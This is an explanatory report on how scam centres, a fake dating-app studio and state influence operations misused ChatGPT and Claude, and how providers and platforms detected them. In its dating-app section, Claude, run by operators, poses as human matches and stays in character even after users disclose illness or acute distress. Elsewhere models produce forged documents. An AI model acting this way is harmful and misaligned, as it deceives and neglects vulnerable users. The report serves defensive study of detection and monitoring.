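A provider that banned people on this evidence would ban about 2,000 honest users for every scammer. Now suppose that WhatsApp sends a list of phone numbers that it connects with scams, and one of them appears in the account. If such a match is 2,000 times likelier for a scammer than for an honest user, the odds become:

5 × 2,000 to 9,999 = 10,000 to 9,999, or about even.

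Counting accounts shows the effect on the investigators' workload. Among 10 million accounts, 1,000 would belong to scammers. A content check that flagged half of the scammers and a tenth of the honest users, which fits the ratio of five to one, would flag about a million accounts, of which only 500 would be scammers'. If the phone numbers appeared in a fifth of scammers' accounts and in one honest account in 10,000, which fits the ratio of 2,000 to one, about 200 accounts would have both the flag and a matching number. Half of those would be scammers'.

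Staff can read 200 accounts, but not a million. They would still have to read them before banning anyone, because about 100 of the users would be innocent. In this example the tip makes the search far more accurate, but it misses 900 of the 1,000 scammers. Investigators can often find others by checking which accounts share a payment card or scripts with a confirmed scammer.

The multiplication assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent among honest users and also among scammers. For example, honest users with suspicious content must be no more likely than other honest users to match a number on WhatsApp's list. This could easily be false, because people also use ChatGPT to check suspicious messages, millions of times a month according to OpenAI. If a woman pastes in a strange investment offer that includes the scammer's phone number, her account contains both pieces of evidence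 even though she is the intended victim.

Suppose that, because of people like her, honest users with flagged content were five times as likely to match the list as honest users in general. The pile would then contain 500 innocent people instead of 100, and only one account in six would be a scammer's. WhatsApp's list alone would be just as accurate, with 200 scammers among about 1,200 matches. The content flag would add nothing, because it would mostly pick out people who were asking about the same scam.

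The figure of 2,000 also depends on what the tip contains. A phone number that only scammers use is strong evidence, but an internet address can be much weaker because many people may share it. Of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI, 30 described reaching ChatGPT through a virtual private network, a service that hides a user's address behind one that other customers may share. OpenAI has not disclosed what WhatsApp's tip about Poipet contained, so outsiders cannot estimate how strong it was.

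### Whether OpenAI should have needed the tip

*LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026), a post on a security blog, quoted OpenAI's findings. A reader who signed as Zsolt asked in reply why OpenAI had not found the operation without WhatsApp's help, how long the scammers had been using ChatGPT, and how much they had paid in subscriptions. They may have paid little if Poipet resembled KK Park, where Okindo said many workers used the free version.

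A message such as "your bonus expires tonight" can look ordinary in ChatGPT but suspicious on WhatsApp, where it might come from a week-old account that 30 strangers have already reported. When a user reports an encrypted chat, WhatsApp receives some of the recent messages and learns that the recipient found them objectionable. OpenAI gets no equivalent report, because the person who receives a message translated by ChatGPT is not OpenAI's customer in that conversation.

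WhatsApp also sees only part of what happens. In August 2026 Meta (2026) described a WhatsApp scam alert that examines messages on the user's own phone and cannot report anything unless the user chooses to share it. This protects privacy, but it means that WhatsApp still depends on people to complain. A man who believes he is in a relationship, and has promised to keep it secret, is unlikely to complain. Meta argues that scammers move people between services so that each company has "only a limited view into the entire scam". This explanation spreads the responsibility, which benefits both Meta and OpenAI, but the 2024 romance-baiting case gives it some support, because OpenAI had the early evidence and Meta needed the tip.

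The answer is much less convincing for the rest of what the Poipet users did. A forged passport, a false police notice demanding a fine, and a ledger of workers' debts in an account where people also discuss escape are all suspicious even without a victim's complaint. When Reuters asked about Okindo's story in 2025, OpenAI replied that its model refuses requests that break its anti-fraud rules and that its investigators watch for abuse, but the model had produced forged documents for the Poipet users.

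OpenAI does not say whether its own checks had flagged any of these accounts before WhatsApp contacted it. If they had, and the flags were waiting for review among thousands of others, the tip mainly helped OpenAI decide where to look first, and more reviewers might have found the network sooner. If nothing had been flagged, the classifiers missed forgeries they should have been able to catch without WhatsApp's help.

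## A network of fake dating apps that used several AI models

A China-based app studio that Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001 ran dating apps on which Claude flirted with users who thought they were talking to a person. The Poipet scammers had asked ChatGPT for forged passports and police notices, which would look suspicious in almost any account. The studio had less need for such requests, and its instructions to Claude resembled those of a lawful chatbot app.

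The studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps for US users and to run the AI personas on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. Writing that many by hand would have taken about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours a day. Yet each persona averaged only about 36 messages a day, which a talkative human could manage, so the pace would not have made a user suspicious.

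The apps made money by giving users a limited allowance for matching and messaging, which they refilled by buying coins in the app. There was no final demand like Date Bait's "kill" that was bound to reveal the fraud, so someone might buy coins for months and conclude only that online dating didn't suit them.

### How the studio divided the work

Claude carried on most of the conversations. The studio told it never to disclose that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, played pre-recorded video when no real person was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

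The studio also recruited real people by invitation and mixed their profiles into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. These workers made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude could not do. They earned money for each message, call and follow. A small AI model from another company suggested three replies to every message, and the worker tapped one. Tapping a reply overrode any reply Claude was about to send, which suggests Claude could answer for the workers when they were slow. A user who had seen a match on live video still couldn't be sure who had written the messages.

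Mixing people and bots also made the bots harder to spot. If a user's five matches were drawn at random from the feed, they would include at least one real person about 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). A video call with that person could then reassure the user about the others. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), argued that this arrangement changes the economics of deception, because people no longer have to keep the relationships going and step in only when a user wants proof.

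Anthropic describes who did what. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the records that such companies and workers usually have.

| Party | Part in the fraud | What it could see | What it could not easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude helped build the apps and ran the AI personas | The personas' instructions, their chats with users, coding work done with Claude | What the apps promised users; who paid and how much |
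| Provider of the small model | Suggested replies to workers, scored faces for attractiveness, checked photos and voice recordings | The messages, photos and recordings it received | That most profiles in the feed were AI personas |
| Provider of the image-editing model | Made profile pictures | The pictures and the requests for them | Where the pictures appeared |
| Paid workers | Video calls, social media follows, choosing replies | Their own matches, the suggested replies, their pay | How many of the other profiles were AI |
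| Apple and Google | Distributed the apps | The publisher, the listing, reviews, complaints, purchases made through the store | Features hidden from reviewers; who or what wrote the messages |
| Outside payment processors | Took some of the payments | Payer, merchant, amount, disputed charges | The conversations that led to the payments |

Every AI company in the table received requests for work that also has lawful uses. A shy person who wants help with writing could ask for three suggested replies to a dating message, and almost anyone could ask for a flattering portrait.

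Anthropic says the studio deliberately misused several providers for separate roles, but it publishes no evidence that the studio split the work to conceal the fraud. The studio could just as well have done so because of cost and the models' capabilities, since suggested replies have to be fast and cheap, and profile pictures need a model that can make images. Whatever the motive, no AI provider could see the whole fraud in its own model's traffic.

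### Why the conversations looked ordinary

A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Anthropic found that the studio's prompt read like one for an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and that neither the charging nor the deception was visible in any exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled.

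The instruction never to disclose automation was not enough to identify the fraud, because an openly artificial companion app could use the same instruction. Users of such an app know that the character is a program, and many want it to stay in character. The instruction becomes deceptive when the operator tells users that everyone on the app is human. The studio made that claim in its advertising but not in Claude's instructions.

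Companion apps are too common for a provider to treat each one as suspect. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) identified 489 in Apple's and Google's stores. Charging users isn't a useful sign of a fake dating app either, because apps that openly offer AI companions also charge. Indicator's *ai companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* cites an estimate that one of these, Linky AI, took $700,000 in in-app purchases in a month.

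The users' messages may have been better evidence. People who know they are talking to a program have little reason to seriously ask it for a live video call or to meet in person. A single request proves little, because some people arrange imaginary dates as roleplay. But if thousands of users made such requests to characters with the same instructions, that would suggest many of them believed the characters were real. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of what users wrote, so nobody outside the company can say how clear the pattern was.

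A review of individual accounts could also have missed the operation. The studio bought access through Chinese resellers and rotated between accounts, so the report on any one account would have covered only part of the traffic. To connect the accounts, investigators would have had to search for the same instructions across many of them. Even then, the traffic would have looked like it came from a popular companion app, but the owner's use of disposable accounts to reach Claude would have been a good reason to investigate further.

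### Users in distress

In a small number of the sampled cases, the harm did appear in Claude's reasoning, the text the model generates before its reply. These included exchanges in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Claude did not refuse to continue, and it stayed in character. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges it sampled or how many of them were like this.

The limits on what Claude could see explain much less here. Claude had no direct way to learn what the adverts promised, but the user's illness or distress was in the conversation. A person in that state may need real help even if they know their companion is artificial. Claude could have dropped the character and suggested a doctor or a crisis line without knowing about the coins or the fake profiles.

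A monitoring system could also have searched the reasoning. A reply that ignores harm to the user identified in the reasoning is a much more specific warning sign than flirtation. It would not have proved fraud, since the same failure could occur on an honest companion app, but it would have given a reviewer a reason to examine the account. Anthropic does not say whether any automated check looked for this combination at the time.

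### What Anthropic did and what remains unknown

Anthropic banned the accounts it attributed to the studio, including many throwaway accounts and others that the studio's employees held directly. It told Apple and Google who published the apps and how the apps evaded review. The studio had hidden some features from reviewers, including the route to outside payment processors, and disguised the similarities between its apps. Anthropic also shared its findings with the other AI developers whose models the studio had used, and published web domains, app identifiers and brand names that other companies could search for.

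These signals were probably more useful than the bans. The studio's apps already used several models, so it may have been able to replace Claude with another one easily. Replacing store listings, publisher accounts and payment arrangements would have taken more effort, though the studio had more than 20 apps and clearly had experience setting these up.

There is no public account of what the recipients did with the information. Anthropic does not say whether Apple and Google removed all the apps, or whether any came back under new names. It knew some variants only by internal numbers, so even a store that acted on every brand name might have missed a few. It also does not say when it banned the accounts. Its report covers operations it disrupted up to August 2026, so the apps could have run for months after the two weeks in April.

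Anthropic does not explain how it found the studio either. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its broader enforcement against account abuse. Such a ban can remove a fraudster without anyone learning of the fraud, and Apple and Google would then receive no warning.

The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 noted in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026) that Anthropic had not named the studio or disclosed victims' losses or any reports to the police. It also noted that no independent party had verified the findings. The count of 25,000 people includes everyone who exchanged messages with a persona, some of whom may never have bought a coin.

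National statistics cannot fill the gap. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, FBI data show that US losses to romance scams rose 38 per cent last year, to nearly $1 billion. But the FBI relies largely on victims to report losses, and many users of these apps may not have known they were victims. Even those who did might not have reported a few small purchases.

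### Which facts would have exposed the apps sooner

Anyone who knew that the apps promised human matches and that Claude was writing most of the matches' messages could establish the deception. The promise was public, but only the studio and Anthropic were in a good position to know that Claude was writing the messages, and Anthropic first had to connect the traffic with a particular app.

AppPricingLab's *Jovia Dating app* preserves a public Google Play listing for Jovia, one of the brand names on Anthropic's list. The listing promised "authentic interactions" and encouraged users to meet in person. A reviewer at Anthropic who compared that promise with the persona instructions would have had strong evidence of fraud within minutes.

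Anthropic could probably have found the app's name. The chat traffic came through resellers, which hid the studio, but the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and programmers normally put an app's name and identifier in its code. Code that invents likes or tracks users who suspect a bot is also much harder to explain innocently than a flirtatious character. As in Date Bait, the work behind the conversations revealed more than the conversations did. Anthropic quotes findings from the studio's developer documents but does not say whether it got the documents from coding sessions with Claude, or how long it had them before anyone read them.

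After approving the apps, Apple and Google could have installed them without telling the publisher and used them as a customer would. A test purchase might have led to the outside payment page that the studio hid during review. The stores could also have compared the apps' public details. Jovia's listing linked to a privacy policy and terms of service for "Lovia", another brand on Anthropic's list, so the stores could have seen the two apps' shared origin without analyzing their code. A shared policy is weak evidence by itself, since honest publishers often own several apps, but the stores could have used it to choose which apps to test together.

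Google had one more source of information than Apple, because the studio ran part of its backend on Google Cloud. Cloud companies do not usually read their customers' data, and customers would object if they did. Google could still have compared the publisher's app store registration with its cloud registration once it had grounds for suspicion.

Store ratings would have been a poor warning. Jovia had 4.4 stars out of five from about 2,100 reviews. Some of the reviews may have been fake, but others could have come from satisfied users who thought their matches were real. The payment processors could have looked for disputed charges or for one merchant behind several supposedly unrelated apps, but neither sign would have shown that the matches were artificial.

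The workers could have reported the fraud without any technical investigation. They knew that the studio paid them for each call and follow, and that a machine wrote many of the words they sent. A few users had evidence too, and outsiders have exposed similar schemes before. Sophos, a security company, learned from victims about fake investment apps in Apple's and Google's stores, after the apps had passed both companies' reviews. A lead from an independent researcher led Anthropic to a Telegram bot for romance scammers, which it described in *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

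A suspicious user of Jovia, however, would have had no reason to contact Anthropic, because the app was not meant to reveal that it used Claude. If the user had complained to the app store, the store would have had one complaint to weigh against the app's good reviews. The studio running the fraud had the best record of potential witnesses, because its software logged which users had begun to suspect a bot.

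## Influence operations that reached people through radio, news sites and large accounts

The dating apps at least left payment records, though Anthropic could not see them. A covert influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, usually takes no money from the people it targets. Its harm chain ends when somebody reads an article or hears a broadcast and perhaps changes their mind, and no company has a record of that. Investigators usually measure how far the material spread instead.

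### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on *The Breakout Scale*, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator. It has six categories. A "community" here is a group of people with a shared interest, such as supporters of one party.

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
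| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media carry its material |
| Five | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person repeats or responds to it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response, or includes a call to violence |

The Breakout Scale is practical because analysts can use it without measuring changes in the audience's behaviour, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains. But influence operations are meant to change behaviour. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous test is to compare what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. An AI provider can't make that comparison because it doesn't know who saw the material. A rating therefore describes an operation's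 opportunity to influence people, which it may have had even if it influenced no one.

The categories also rank operations by the routes their content takes, not by audience size. An article on a regional news site can put an operation in Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it, while a post with 150,000 views stays in Category Two if it never leaves X and nobody prominent picks it up. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale suits operations that seek virality but has proved limited for others. For example, private threats that frightened a dozen exiles into silence would rank near the bottom, though they might have achieved everything their sponsor wanted.

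### Six posts from one prompt

"Fish Food", an operation OpenAI described in February 2026, comes close to a natural experiment, an unplanned comparison that holds many things constant. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated batches of short English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. A single prompt once produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

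The same user, prompt and model produced all six posts, so OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The figures fit that reading fairly well:

Views: 150,000 ÷ 57 ≈ 2,600

Followers: 600,000 ÷ 827 ≈ 730

The larger account had about 730 times as many followers as the smaller one and got about 2,600 times as many views. If views rose in exact proportion to followers, the remaining factor of roughly 3.6 would come from everything else, including the wording, the time of day, reposts and X's recommendation system.

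OpenAI gives these figures only for the top and bottom posts, so the four in between could fit the pattern badly. View counts can also be false. Operators used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. The platform let users choose how many artificial views an account should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. Nothing suggests that Fish Food's operators bought views, but X is much better placed than OpenAI to check.

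A larger limitation is that AI wrote all six posts, so the comparison can't show whether a human writer would have attracted more or fewer views, or how much work the user saved by getting seven posts at once.

OpenAI and X each held part of the evidence that connected the accounts. X could see six apparently unrelated accounts publishing six differently worded posts, which a search for duplicate text could easily miss. OpenAI could see that the posts came from one prompt, but it could not confirm how they got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts. OpenAI rated the operation at the top of Category Three because the material spread widely on social media but no mainstream outlet appeared to amplify it. The user had also drafted proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that anyone had carried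 them out.

### A radio station in the Central African Republic

*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI's first detailed account of such operations, reported that they had not significantly increased their audience by using its services. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), Nimmo explained this by saying that AI helps with volume and translation but not with getting material in front of people in a credible way. Operators who already have a radio station already have a credible way to reach people.

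Anthropic removed the account of a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, Central African Republic, in a case it tracks as GTG-04001. The user produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded in 2017. The user chose the topics and talking points, which favoured Russia and attacked France, and Claude turned them into scripts, graphics and social media posts. The station presented this material as the work of local journalists. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian state training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime.

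Most of the content could have come from an ordinary local reporter. The office work was much more revealing, as it was in the scam centres. The user had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and score employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user gave the scoring a neutral label and kept using it. The user also wanted to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources.

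Despite all this evidence in the account, Anthropic first identified the network through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian operations abroad. In July 2026 the investigators published invoices for ChatGPT and Claude that they had traced to a leading member of Politology in the country. Politology is an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner's network and is now reportedly controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that the invoices carried a Western name and the address of a flat in central Madrid. A provider looking only at these billing details would have seen an ordinary customer in Spain. The invoices probably belong to the same case, because Anthropic believes its user was Politology's local media coordinator, but Anthropic does not name the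 user and neither organisation's account confirms the link.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day and Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it. Anthropic gives no listening figures. The station was on air for years before Claude existed, so the ban may have made its programmes slower or more expensive to produce without reducing its audience.

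The other organisations in this chain had little reason to help stop the operation. A bank usually wants to stop a payment it recognises as a scam, but Radio Lengo Songo was part of the operation, and the user prepared some of the material for the president's spokesperson. The national broadcaster might have acted on a warning if it didn't already know where the programmes came from.

Of the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, those that reached the most real people used state media. In one, four accounts supplied text to Russian outlets including RT and Sputnik. Anthropic could match only some of Claude's text with published items, which ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast. It could not determine how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

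### Seventy fake news sites with few readers

The operation GTG-54002 published far more than the Russian user in Bangui could have broadcast, but apparently reached far fewer people. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operators used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real journalists' work for about 70 fake news sites. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles.

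The sites had no consistent politics. The operators rewrote the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, or added a political angle to stories that had none. Anthropic concluded from this that they were selling influence to clients. About 318 articles were about the Democratic Republic of Congo. Most of these supported its government, and many covered its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that a client had a stake in that conflict but could not identify one, and it found no evidence that any government directed the work.

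Anthropic had unusually good evidence because one account produced the material for all the sites. A reader of any single site would see a slanted local newspaper, but an investigator with access to the account could see the same story going out in contradictory versions. The web host could also have connected the sites, because the operators ran them all from one shared installation and had registered the addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

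Anthropic rated the network Category Two and says it disrupted the operation early, before it could build a genuine audience. The disruption can only have been early in terms of audience, because the bans in Anthropic's report date from December 2025 onwards, so the network had been publishing for at least nearly three months, and it had put out an average of 127 articles per site. It may have had few readers because Anthropic stopped it in time, or because few people want to read rewritten news on an unknown site. The operators also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which can take time and leaves few public traces. The host's visitor logs would show readership better than the likes and shares that outsiders can count.

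### A school hoax in Peru and a reply from a Polish politician

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two operations that hid behind apparently independent researchers and journalists. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", targeted Latin America. Its operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

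The operators ran a Social Research Center that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Under the false name Mia Clark, they hired researchers in the region and paid them salaries. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing that they worked for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, and that many contained original work. A classifier for AI-written propaganda would have flagged little in them.

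The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But in most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material.

One of the reports described a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's regional education authority and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and some Ukrainians still honour him as a fighter for independence. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event at a school.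 A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

That response made Dark Clark the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had come across. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The rating rests on solid evidence that the politician responded to the story. The evidence that the operators caused the event is weaker, because it starts with their own report, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit elsewhere for events they had nothing to do with. A newspaper story about a school event can confirm that the event took place without showing who sent the email. The rating also does not measure how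 many Poles or Peruvians changed their opinion of Ukraine.

If the claim is true, the operation that spread furthest on the scale depended on a fake email address, schools that complied and a long-standing dispute between Poles and Ukrainians. A head teacher who phoned the education authority, or an email service that noticed a new account posing as a government office, could have stopped it without an AI company's help. OpenAI was at a disadvantage because the operators reported on their work after doing it. Still, the Polish article that NPR cites appeared on 2 July, at least a month after the email. In that time, someone who had read a report on the Peruvian events could have warned journalists in Poland that the story might be planted.

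The operators claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology ran Dark Clark. The invoices from the Central African Republic don't settle the question either, because nobody has connected the accounts involved with the Latin American ones.

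Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught". An earlier case supports this. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, after investigating some AI-written social media posts that promoted it. This use of ChatGPT was minor, but it led investigators to the whole organisation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that ChatGPT had not written the institute's articles. Of the 36 that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The institute had a small audience and a rating at the low end of Category Three.

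### Invented journalists and real editors

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", relied on ChatGPT for more of its public material. Its operators polished long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then offered them to editors under seven false names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished, the first in July 2025 and the last in October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, though that figure is a poor guide to how many people read a particular article. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British site.

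The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. This is a second useful comparison because the same group used the same company's models for both. It is less controlled than the Fish Food comparison because a long article might have done better than a short comment even with the same distribution.

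Linvill thought AI had not only saved the Iranians effort but also given them English convincing enough for legitimate outlets, which similar operations would have struggled to produce a few years ago. If so, Nimmo's contrast between content and distribution is too sharp, because good prose can persuade an editor to distribute it. The argument is weaker for the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where one of the invented authors also posted, because anybody can sign up there and staff do not review posts before they appear.

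Editors can check things that an AI provider can't easily. In another case from February 2026, "No Bell", African news sites published articles by a supposed PhD graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research archive and found no trace of the author. An editor could have made the same searches before publishing, or asked for a video call. The operation's Facebook pages had little success, with the largest at about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, but the articles on news sites were enough to place the operation at the low end of Category Four.

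OpenAI says that in its 30 published influence cases, operations that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. That is plausible, but the Breakout Scale can't prove it, because any operation that gets mainstream coverage is placed in Category Four by definition. No Bell ranks above Fish Food on the scale, but a post with 150,000 views may well have had more readers than an article on a small news site. Only the sites have the figures needed to check this.

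### How early a provider can stop an operation

Anthropic says that a social media company usually sees an operation once the material is circulating, while Anthropic may see it while it is being built and can often disrupt it "before it gets off the ground". It also says that it can no longer see an operation once it is live.

Anthropic says it disrupted "several" of the nine operations before they could find an audience, but it doesn't give a number. Some of its cases support this. By August 2026 it had stopped an operator in Kenya who was preparing fake grassroots posts for the 2027 general election. Its own detection systems found the Malaysian platform, whose fake news site had existed only since May 2026, although the operators already had about a thousand fake accounts on X. The Central African case is a clear exception, because the station was broadcasting daily and the first lead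 came from outside Anthropic. The French network had thousands of articles online. The reused templates in the Central African case also suggest that the operators had done most of their planning before they gave Claude anything to write.

Some operators give the model information about an operation while it is running. Dark Clark's operators had ChatGPT write up their results, and a user behind the Burke Institute repeatedly asked it to summarise what a group of Telegram channels had been posting. The Malaysian operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards that counted likes and views, which ran into the millions for one official. A provider can learn a good deal from such records if it allows for exaggeration. Anthropic checks its findings against public reporting, outside research and data from other platforms.

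Early detection also makes it hard to measure how much a ban achieves. When a provider bans an operator who has no audience yet, nobody can observe how large the audience would have become, though Anthropic's own cases suggest that it would often have been tiny. The operator may also continue with other tools, as seems to have happened with a Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister.

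## A Chinese influence campaign that went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. Takaichi had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement and banned the account.

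The user already had most of a plan in October. It had six parts:

- spreading negative comments about Takaichi
- criticising her stance on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents
- stirring up anger about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- drawing attention to US tariffs and away from relations with China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

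The status report covered the first five and did not mention Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT had withheld advice from someone who already knew roughly what to do, so the refusal may have done very little to hinder the campaign.

Another AI model may have taken over the planning, but a colleague could also have finished the plan without any AI. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that the campaign probably used Chinese models that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI's written account is more cautious. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim was not specifically about the Takaichi campaign. The evidence that the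 campaign used another AI model is stronger for its pictures. An account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, posted five cartoons with the campaign's hashtag and labelled four of them as AI-generated. The cartoons did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

### Posts that almost nobody saw

According to the status report, the campaign had launched several hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found a few posts on X, Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were created around then. The posts accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about the effect of US tariffs on Japanese farming, as the plan had proposed. The phrase was so rare that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. In November, accounts posting the same memes switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag,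 and one YouTube channel used both versions for the same video.

OpenAI needed the hashtag from the user's report to find this material. None of it appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so the company could not have found it by searching its own records for matching text.

The campaign reached very few people. A month after the YouTube channel opened, none of its videos about Takaichi had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the posts on X typically got no likes or replies. According to the user, the platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. If that is true, the takedowns limited the campaign much more than ChatGPT's refusal did, and the posts OpenAI found were only those that remained. The user had little reason to invent such a setback, though officials may exaggerate a platform's resistance to excuse poor results.

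Other accounts attacked Takaichi before the election of 8 February 2026, which her party won by a landslide. Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election* reports an analysis by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which judged that the accounts had a limited effect. X had restricted or frozen more than 40 per cent of them by 4 February, about two weeks after their most intensive posting began. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank, described a network that portrayed Takaichi as corrupt and militaristic, and considered it very likely Chinese. There is no public evidence that the ChatGPT user's colleagues ran either set of accounts, so these later attacks aren't evidence that the October campaign recovered.

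### What displacement does to a provider's results

Displacement to other tools can cancel most of the benefit of good detection. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that 100 groups try to use a provider's model for an influence campaign. The provider catches 60 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of those it catches find a substitute. Then 60 groups lose the model, 54 of them carry on with something else, and six give up:

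0.60 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.06, or 6 per cent of all attempts.

The other 94 campaigns go ahead, 40 of them with the provider's model and 54 without it. Better detection would not help much. If the provider caught 90 per cent of the groups instead of 60, it would stop nine campaigns instead of six, and catching every group would stop only ten. If detection stayed at 60 per cent but the share of caught groups that found a substitute fell from 90 to 80 per cent, the provider would stop 12.

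This count treats a displaced campaign as if it had lost nothing, but the substitute may be worse or take time to set up. Let *q* be the harm a displaced campaign does, as a fraction of the harm it would have done with the original model. If all 100 campaigns would have been equally harmful, the total harm falls by:

0.60 × (1 − 0.90 × *q*)

The table applies this to four cases. For the delay, it assumes that a campaign has to run in the ten weeks before an election, does equal harm each week, and loses the first two weeks while its operators find a substitute.

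| Substitute | *q* | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, available at once | 1.0 | 6% |
| Equally good, two weeks late | 0.8 | 17% |
| Half as effective, available at once | 0.5 | 33% |
| Half as effective, two weeks late | 0.4 | 38% |

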